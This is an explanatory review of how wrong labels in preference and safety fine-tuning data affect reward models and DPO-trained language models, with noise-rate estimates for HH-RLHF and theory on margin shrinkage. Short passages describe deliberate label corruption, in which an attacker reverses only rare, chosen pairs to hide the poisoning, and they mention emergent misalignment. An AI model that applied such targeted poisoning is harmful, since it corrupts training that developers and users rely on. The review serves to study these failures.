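# How wrong labels in preference and safety fine-tuning data affect what language models learn

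## How models learn from preference and safety labels, and what a wrong label is

A label is wrong if it differs from the one a careful, informed judge would give, and label noise is the presence of wrong labels in training data. For language models, most of the labels that matter after pretraining are judgements about text, such as which of two answers is better, whether an answer is unsafe, or which reply the model should imitate. Developers collect these labels from paid annotators, users and other language models (AI feedback). The noise rate, written ε, is the share of labels that are wrong. For comparisons between two answers, it is the share of pairs whose order is reversed. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts this share at 20 to 40% of the pairs in common use.

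### Imitation, comparison and reward

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025) gives this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce each response token by token. The loss is the negative log-probability of the next token, as in pretraining, but it covers only the response tokens. SFT treats every example response as a good one, so it trains the model on bad responses in the same way as on good ones.

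The next stage usually trains on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Lambert points out that the chosen response is better than the alternative but not necessarily correct, since both may contain mistakes. So the label is wrong only if the rejected response is better, even when the chosen one contains a factual error.

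To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, developers mostly assume that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r the score and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

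A reward model estimates these scores. It is typically the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. The reward margin, m, is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Training lowers −log σ(m), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a margin of +2 and 2.13 for a pair with a margin of −2. Each pair pushes the model to increase its margin with strength σ(−m), which is 0.12 for the first pair and 0.88 for the second. The model ranks the second pair against its label, so that pair pushes about seven times as strongly, whether the model or the label is wrong.

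Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the policy's expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model (normally the SFT model). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

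Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with A the chosen response and B the rejected one:

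L = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

The implicit reward, β log [π / π₀], measures how much more likely the policy is to write a response than the reference model was. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin between their rewards is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which gives an implied probability of two thirds that the chosen response wins. Under DPO, a reversed pair directly changes the model that people will use, whereas under RLHF it first changes a reward model, which then scores many responses that no annotator saw.

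Current systems combine these methods. Lambert contrasts two recipes, InstructGPT and Tülu 3. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI recipe, used about 10,000 imitation examples and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe, used roughly a million examples for SFT and a million preference pairs, and ended with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds of training.

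### Three forms of a safety label

All the examples that follow use one exchange from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpful and harmless replies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the exchange. A user asks for a singer's home address. One response is "No. That would be illegal and unethical." The other supplies an address and warns that it may be out of date.

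A safety judgement about this exchange can enter training as a tag that marks a single response as safe or unsafe. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular safety datasets, contain such tags, and developers use them to train filters that check other models' output. The judgement can also be a preference pair with the refusal as the chosen response, as in HH-RLHF, or an SFT example with the refusal as the reply for the model to imitate.

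An error looks different in each form. In a pair, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. In SFT, the example answer is wrong because it gives the address or needlessly refuses a harmless prompt, and there is no rejected response to show what the model should avoid. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem specific to tags. Many safety datasets show the annotator a prompt and a response but ask for only one label, and annotators may judge the whole exchange when the instructions ask about the response alone. A refusal to give the address could then be tagged "unsafe" because the request was unsafe.

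### Kinds of wrong label

To count wrong labels, experimenters need correct ones to compare them with. They usually get these from a gold reward model, whose ranking they treat as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model for this and called a preference noisy if it differed from that model's ranking. Experimenters can then add errors of a known kind and amount.

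**Random error** does not depend on the content of the example. The standard case is a slip of the mouse. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models it by flipping each clean label with the same probability ε. At ε = 0.1, the address pair has a one in ten chance of having the disclosure labeled as the chosen response, and the label on a pair of soup recipes has the same chance of being flipped.

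**Error that grows as two responses get closer in quality** is more like what tired or unsure people produce. Im and Li model this by having the annotator pick A over B with probability σ((g(A) − g(B)) / ω), where g is the true score and a larger ω means vaguer judgement. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and their average margin for the address pair was 9.16. If that were the true gap and ω were 1, the label would be reversed about once in 9,500 times. If the disclosure were replaced with a second, slightly clumsier refusal, half a point worse than the first, the label would be reversed 38% of the time. An imperfect AI judge can produce a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues simulate one by adding Gaussian noise to each gold score, so the order flips whenever the noise outweighs the gap.

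When ω is 1, this second process is exactly the one that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Some labels are wrong relative to the gold order, but a reward model with enough data can still recover the true score differences from them, because reversals are more frequent when the gap between scores is smaller. Uniform random flips break that link and shrink the margins of a fitted model.

**Systematic error** occurs more often when the example has some feature, of which the best known is length. The disclosure in the address pair is several times as long as the refusal, so an annotator who favours long, obliging answers will tend to choose it, and to make the same mistake on every curt refusal in the dataset. Collecting more labels from that annotator does not cancel the error. For this reason, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests training methods against both random and length-dependent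 flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes label errors more generally, in two stages. The annotator first forms a judgement that matches the true intention, and a contamination step then reverses it with a probability that depends on the example. A classifier estimates that probability from features of the text.

**Deliberate corruption** is mislabeling by someone who wants the model to learn the wrong thing. An attacker with access to the data could, for example, reverse the labels only on pairs in which the user asks for a private address. This statistically resembles systematic error, but the attacker chooses which feature the errors depend on, and can choose one rare enough to leave the overall noise rate almost unchanged.

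### Mistakes and disagreements

All of this assumes that there is a right label, but people often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from human label variation, meaning legitimate differences of judgement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats variation that hides the true label as noise and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal.

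The second kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found substantial disagreement on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples they checked by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved such things as length, level of detail or an unclear prompt. Annotators also disagreed about refusals. For example, they were split when a user asked which concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response declined while the other engaged enthusiastically.

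Expertise does not always resolve disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. This is a problem for any definition of label noise that relies on a careful, informed judge. Such a definition works for the address pair, where these judges would nearly all agree, but in the video game example, calling the minority's label an error means deciding whose judgement counts.

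Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement among annotators of safety data by cause, because the remedies differ. Some annotators misunderstand the task and need better training. Sometimes the written policy is ambiguous and needs rewriting. Other annotators disagree because they hold different values, which quality control cannot change. They concede that the last two causes are hard to separate, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

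A dataset that keeps only one binary label per pair loses the information needed to tell these cases apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that even an unlimited number of such labels is not enough if they are anonymous. When the labels on a pair split 50/50, every annotator may be unsure and liable to answer differently another day, half may firmly prefer the refusal and half the other response, or all may consider the two equal but have had no way to record a tie. These three situations produce identical data, so no test on that data can reliably distinguish them. Even when 70% of labels favour the refusal, the share of hidden ties can be anything from zero to 60%.

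Two changes to the collection process resolve the ambiguity. The first is to ask the same person twice, since wavering annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while firmly divided annotators contradict only each other. The second is to allow "no preference" as an answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that both are needed to resolve the ambiguity fully. Even then, repetition shows only whether an annotator's answers are stable, not whether they are legitimate, because an annotator who has misread the instructions will misread them again.

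Training does not restore the lost information. Zhang and colleagues trained some standard reward models on majority labels and others on every individual annotation. In both cases, the models scored one response above the other by about as wide a margin when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Suppose the address pair enters training reversed, and the model fits it. The model may have memorised the label, which means fitting it in a way that does not carry over to unseen examples. It would then score the disclosure higher for this singer and this wording, but still score refusals higher whenever someone asks for another person's address. Or the error may have generalised, making the model more willing to give out private addresses in general. The training loss on the reversed pair can be the same in both cases, so any test has to use examples from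 outside the training set. Experiments on label noise do this in three ways.

The most direct measure of preference learning is accuracy on held-out pairs with clean labels. Im and Li count a new pair as an error if its reward margin is zero or negative, and the same test works for a reward model's scores or for DPO's implicit reward. The test labels need to be clean because errors in them distort the measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a model that is right on 90% of pairs will appear to score 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a perfect model will appear to score 80%.

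A second approach judges the responses the policy writes, because ranking two finished texts and writing one are different skills. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Gao and colleagues compared the policy's responses with those of the SFT model it started from, on the same unseen prompts, using the gold reward model as judge. In this comparison, a win rate of 50% means that preference training produced no measured improvement.

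The first two measures normally use test prompts on the same topics as the training data, while the third uses prompts on other topics, so a model could pass the first two and still fail the third. For example, after fine-tuning a model on requests for private addresses, an evaluator might ask it about medicines, money or its own aims and check whether its answers have changed. The extreme result is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful or incorrect examples from a narrow field.

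## Sources and rates of error in human and AI labels

Gao and colleagues base their estimate of 20 to 40% on a table of published figures, which range from 19 to 37% for people, 15 to about 41% for AI judges and 21 to 37% for reward models. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's choice. The figure for people instead measures how often two human judges disagreed with each other. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, on which Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that judges agreed 81% of the time when both picked a side and 63% when ties counted too. The figures for AI judges and reward models are mostly rates of disagreement with human labels, where either the model or the label may be wrong.

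A disagreement rate is usually higher than the error rate behind it. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two annotators each get it wrong independently with probability ε. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% means that ε is about 11%. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives an ε of about 16%. These conversions fail when annotators share a bias, because errors they make together never show up as disagreement. The conversions also don't apply to comparisons that have no right answer.

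### Five measurements of HH-RLHF

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring an error rate for HH-RLHF in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their lab, all experienced with RLHF, relabeled 160 pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The majority preferred the originally rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. The majority therefore contradicted the original label in at least a third of the pairs where it picked a side. The sample is small (the 25% has a margin of error of about seven points), and the three annotators often disagreed. Their kappa (κ) was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

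Other researchers have checked human labels against models' judgments. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and computed each pair's average margin, which is the score of the human-preferred response minus the score of the other. The margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. To check whether such pairs were mislabeled, the researchers had GPT-4 judge a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative margins. Two quite different kinds of model therefore disagreed with many of the same labels, though they could share a bias.

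Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a trained model's predictions contradict them. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. Their estimates for other datasets range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 47.8% for SHP, a set of comparisons from online forums. A similar audit of safety datasets estimated that 6.16% of labels were wrong. Pan and colleagues' high estimates may partly result from treating each response separately, which ignores that a good response can be rejected simply because the other was better.

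| Measurement on HH-RLHF | Rate | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three researchers' majority prefers the rejected response (Yeh and colleagues) | 25% | Error, if the majority is right |
| Anthropic researchers disagree with crowd workers (Wang and colleagues) | about 37% | Disagreement between people |
| AI judge disagrees with the human label (Gao and colleagues) | about 30% | Disagreement with a model |
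| Ten reward models give a negative average margin (Wang and colleagues) | about 25% | Disagreement with models trained on the same labels |
| Cleanlab flags the label of a single response (Pan and colleagues) | 39% | Disagreement with a model |

### How filtering raises agreement

Reported agreement is often much higher in newer datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted κ of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, for more than 40,000 pairs. They recruited specialists for science, code and languages other than English, which probably helped. But the 0.89 was measured after filtering: they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart.

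Such filtering can raise κ considerably. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports that κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar steps. When Zhang and colleagues put the discarded judgements back, they found a κ of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, their other dataset. This filtering removes both careless answers and considered minority opinions, so the rise in κ can't show how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

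### Why labels go wrong

Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from their notes on the 160 pairs. They then counted how often each occurred among the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed and among those for which the annotators agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source | Example | Low-agreement pairs | "Both bad" pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabeling | A user wants more ideas for dates. The chosen reply only talks about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing and hiking. | 2% | 0% |
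| Subjective question without context | Legoland or shopping for a visitor to San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | Recommending reading software at once, or asking about the budget first | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about making friends in a new city, which a strict judge would call equally useless | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | Both replies help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
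| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | Both replies miss the point of a joke | 4% | 36% |

Most plain mistakes by annotators would fall among the pairs where the majority preferred the rejected response, because the people checking a plain mistake will agree on it. Yeh and colleagues give no breakdown for those pairs, so the 2% does not show that annotators rarely make plain mistakes.

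The last two rows show how an annotation form can produce noisy labels. The original annotators had to choose one response and could not mark both as bad, so when both were bad they chose arbitrarily or on some minor detail. Neither order of the burglary pair is a good label, because both mark an unsafe reply as chosen. Poor prompts also produce noise. HH-RLHF includes greetings and a request to guess the user's eye colour, and no response to these is clearly better than another. In longer conversations, a bad reply early on becomes part of the prompt for the final comparison.

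Near-equal responses are probably the largest source of inconsistent labels. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the others, agreement was still only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale similar to κ. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both preferred one answer, κ averaged 0.68.

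People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, so they were the best placed to judge. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Even when they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again only 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". If each person had a fixed preference and made independent errors, 32% disagreement would mean an error rate of 20% per judgement. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% could be off by about ten points.

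AI judges have trouble with the same kind of pair. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, asked repeatedly about two subtly different responses, picked each about half the time. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares AI labels for corrected sentences with the consensus of four people. The labels matched in 77.4% of cases when three AI judges were unanimous, and in 57.9% when they split two to one. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. The match rates leave out pairs on which people couldn't agree, so they probably overstate the AI labels' accuracy. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports a κ of 0.63 to 0.66 between an AI judge and one native speaker per language on whole responses in English, Korean and Chinese. That is close to the agreement between people in some of the studies above, but with only one annotator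 per language, agreement between people on the same pairs couldn't be measured.

The remaining causes are harder to count. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions, interface design and gradual drift in an annotator's standards. A tired annotator's label looks like any other, so researchers can rarely tell from a finished dataset how many labels are wrong because of fatigue. Errors from lack of knowledge are easier to detect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people without AI help for checking facts matched the reference labels less often than AI annotators guided by people, especially on objective tasks.

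Guidelines and training can also change the labels even when annotators make no mistakes. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while the ratings from another company, which handled the multilingual data, clustered around "slightly better". The dataset's creators suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the responses. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that such causes interact; for example, an ambiguous sentence may produce disagreement only because people from different groups read it differently.

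### Whether annotators have a preference to report

All of these explanations assume that the annotator has a preference and reports it more or less accurately. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often false. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answer questions they have no opinion on and give a different answer months later. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as answers that result from misreading the task.

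Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people rate similar prompts consistently, using two datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

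The PRISM figure is weaker than it looks because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response. In the rest, the person scored different responses to much the same prompt, and different scores may have been right. The best evidence in the paper is the 44 cases where the model was also the same. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words, which suggests they misread it the first time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled view. They judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so the split is an interpretation. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the split can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

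PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but it has three pairs that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. When an annotator rated both prompts in one of these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 7.9% of the paired ratings the annotator rated the other prompt worse by more than 15 points.

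Their most striking results concern harm labels. For these they used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio of annotator a on a harm theme t, such as privacy or self-harm:

ratio(a, t) = variance of a's ratings within theme t / average variance of a's ratings in random sets of prompts of the same size

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the ratio of how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme to how much they varied across random prompts, using only themes in which the annotator had rated at least five prompts. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators averaged below 1. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with an annotator's mean harm rating, and the less inconsistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If that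 is right, errors in unreliable safety labels don't cancel out, because unreliable annotators tend to label harmful requests acceptable.

These numbers warrant caution. The appendix describes a simulation that draws five annotators per prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the rating is above 50. Using only the less inconsistent half flips 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the more inconsistent half flips 11. The headline figure may come from adding these two counts, which total 18.7% of prompts. The 13-point gap is the difference between the two halves, so removing one of them would move the overall mean by only about half that amount.

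The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it compares ratings of different prompts. For example, PluriHarms has two prompts about student records at the same school. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one more invasive, and its average rating was 51, against 28 for the other. An annotator who notices the difference has more variance within the theme, and so a higher ratio, than one who gives both the same score. An annotator who rates nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100 gets a low ratio and a high mean, however carefully they read. Some of the −0.65 could come from this.

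Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from annotators' traits, including age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures. None had more than a small effect. In their model for PluriHarms, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variance and the annotator's identity for about a ninth. So a developer can't fix the problem by screening out certain kinds of people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on the ratio would improve a reward model.

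### Error or legitimate disagreement

Many researchers think that most disagreement between annotators isn't error. Their main evidence is a sample of disagreements that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand. In MultiPref, differences in response length played a part in 38% of the cases, an unclear task in 20%, and errors in 14%. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 44%, 22% and 24%. Xu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that fewer than 25% of preference disagreements are pure annotation error.

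That goes further than the data allow. The category covers errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, which one annotator may miss and another may consider unimportant, but not annotators' own slips. The researchers also had to infer the causes of disagreement from the texts, so they would probably have attributed a disagreement caused by a misclick to length if one answer was much longer.

Better evidence that disagreement isn't just error comes from cases where it follows stable differences between people, since misclicks wouldn't. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, finds that annotators' education and experience of toxic content, and how such traits interact with a prompt's content, explain systematic disagreement about harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a similar result from DICES, another safety dataset, in which demographic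 factors predicted disagreement. The PluriHarms finding is compatible with what Ghafouri and colleagues found using the same ratings, because traits can predict how harmful a person finds a prompt without predicting how much that person's ratings vary within a theme. The disagreement probably includes both error and real differences in judgment.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the distinction between labelling errors and legitimate disagreement matters because training on pooled judgements can turn several acceptable answers into a single target. The distinction also affects how to interpret a quoted noise rate. Suppose two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and errors are independent, each annotator is wrong about 18% of the time. If opinion is evenly and legitimately split on 40% of the pairs, those pairs produce 20 points of the disagreement, and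 the error rate on the rest is about 9%. If opinion is split this way on 60% of the pairs, those pairs account for all of the disagreement, and the error rate on the rest is zero. A developer who treats the 30% as the error rate ε overstates the error in all three cases, and in the last case any labels they "corrected" would be minority opinions rather than errors.

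## Randomly reversed preferences

Suppose a random 20% of the preference pairs in a dataset are reversed. These errors favour no particular wrong answer, so they largely cancel out over many pairs. A model trained on such data usually learns the right preferences, but it learns them more weakly and needs more data to do so.

### How flips shrink the reward margin

Let p be the probability that annotators would choose response A over response B if they never slipped, and suppose that a slip reverses the recorded label with probability ε. The dataset lists A as chosen if the annotator picked A and did not slip, or picked B and did:

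observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward margin is the log-odds of winning. With unlimited clean labels, the fitted margin would be log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. With the noisy labels, it is log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The margin roughly halves but stays positive, so the reward model still ranks A first.

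Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the sign survives:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies response A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. If 90% of the labels would favor A without noise, 20% noise lowers that share to 74%, which cuts the lead from 40 points to 24. At 50% noise, the lead is zero and the labels carry no information. Above 50%, the model learns the opposite preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives the same relation with a reliability weight, 1 − ε, that can differ from pair to pair.

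*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trains a model to match texts that express the same preference, using 750 examples that each contain a right match and a misleading one. Swapping the two in a random 10% of the examples lowered accuracy on a hard test from 80.0% to 77.1%, and swapping them in 30% lowered it to 64.1%. With half the examples swapped, accuracy was 48.6%, almost the same as before training (48.3%). With 90% swapped, it was 17.3%, because the model had learned to prefer the misleading match.

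Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. At 20% noise, a margin of 0.41 (p = 0.6) falls to 0.24, a loss of about 40%, while a margin of 4.60 (p = 0.99) falls to 1.35, a loss of about 70%. No margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however obvious the choice. In principle, random flips therefore make it harder for a reward model to distinguish a bad answer from a disastrous one.

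Real reward models can exceed this limit. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF were reversed at random, no margin should be above 1.10, but Wang and colleagues' ten reward models gave the address pair an average margin of 9.16. Either annotators rarely mislabel such clear pairs, or the models are more confident than their labels justify.

Whether smaller margins matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough when a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. In RLHF with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the size of the margin also matters, because the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(margin/β). With β at 0.5, the clean margin of 2.20 multiplies those odds by 81, and the noisy margin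 of 1.05 multiplies them by only 8. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, but a developer could only partly compensate with a weaker penalty, because noise shrinks large margins by a larger factor than small ones.

### How much more data noisy labels require

Even if flips preserve the order on average, a finite dataset may get it wrong by chance. Imagine that n people compare the same two responses. The share who choose A varies from sample to sample with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). To distinguish A's lead from chance, it should be at least two standard errors, which gives:

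n = 1 / [(1 − 2ε)² (p − ½)²]

A close pair with p = 0.6 needs 100 comparisons with clean labels, about 278 when 20% of the labels are randomly reversed, and 2,500 when 40% are. Noise at rate ε multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Noise rate | Share of the lead that remains | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
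| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

These factors apply to close pairs. When one response is strongly preferred, clean labels hardly vary, so noise adds proportionally more variation. At p = 0.9, randomly reversing 20% of labels raises the number of comparisons needed about sixfold, although that number is small with or without noise.

Reducing label noise by 10 percentage points helps more when the labels are noisier. A cut from 20% to 10% is equivalent to collecting 1.8 times as much data, while a cut from 40% to 30% is equivalent to collecting four times as much.

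Independent sources of noise also compound, because their factors of 1 − 2ε multiply. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are already wrong at random and an experimenter flips another 20%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the dataset, so the total noise rate is 35%. The actual noise rate in an experiment with "20% noise" on HH-RLHF may therefore be considerably higher.

### When a model can average across pairs

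Few datasets contain hundreds of labels for the same pair, so the averaging has to happen across different pairs that the model represents similarly. Im and Li analyse when this works.

Their theorem concerns a simplified task in which the model chooses between two one-token responses, such as yes and no. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of d numbers. Prompts whose correct response is the first form one cluster of embeddings, and the rest form another. A parameter γ describes how tight the clusters are, and the angle between their centres measures their separation. Training adjusts only the layer that converts embeddings into token probabilities, and stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Longer training could let a model memorise individual flipped labels.

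Early in training, the decision boundary depends mainly on the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Random flips put some prompts in the wrong group, which pulls the two averages closer together but barely changes the direction from one to the other. The boundary therefore ends up in nearly the right place.

For N training pairs, the theorem gives this guarantee with high probability:

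if ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N), then error on new pairs ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here c is a constant, and C depends on the separation between the clusters. The noise rate appears in the condition for the bound to hold, but not in the bound itself. Noise therefore does almost no harm up to a threshold, which moves towards 50% as the dataset grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required N grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which includes the factor from the simple calculation. Looser clusters increase the required N further.

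Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly one half at ε = ½ and that the error curve has no curvature there, so accuracy approaches 50% in a nearly straight line. This follows from symmetry, because reversing every label changes the noise rate from ε to 1 − ε and turns right answers into wrong ones. The curve above 50% noise must therefore mirror the curve below it, with the accuracies at ε and 1 − ε adding up to 100%. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, accuracy was 64.1% at 30% noise and 34.6% at 70%, which add up to 98.7%.

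The theorem's formal conditions are much stricter than its informal statement suggests. One requires the centres of the clusters to be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite. Another limits how far apart they can be for a dataset of a given size, so meeting both requires more than 26 billion training pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings have a length of about 140 and the averages of the two groups differ by 5 to 18, which would be an angle of only a few degrees. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a real preference dataset, and its practical value depends on whether real models follow the same pattern.

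Im and Li first trained a linear model on simulated clusters. As predicted, tighter clusters and more data kept accuracy high over a wider range of noise rates. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that a model with a given trait would or would not agree with. These labels are cleaner than HH-RLHF's, so they could start close to zero noise. They raised the noise rate to 50% in steps of five percentage points, tried DPO and two related losses (IPO and SLiC), and averaged ten runs for each setting.

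One trait was a "desire to remove safety precautions", and the embeddings of its two groups of statements lay close together. The other was a "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning bargains with agents one cannot communicate with, and its two groups lay further apart. Accuracy on acausal trades, the better-separated trait, held up to a higher noise rate and then fell more steeply, while accuracy on removing safety precautions soon approached a straight-line decline. The pattern was similar for all three losses and when the errors came from vague judgement instead of uniform flips.

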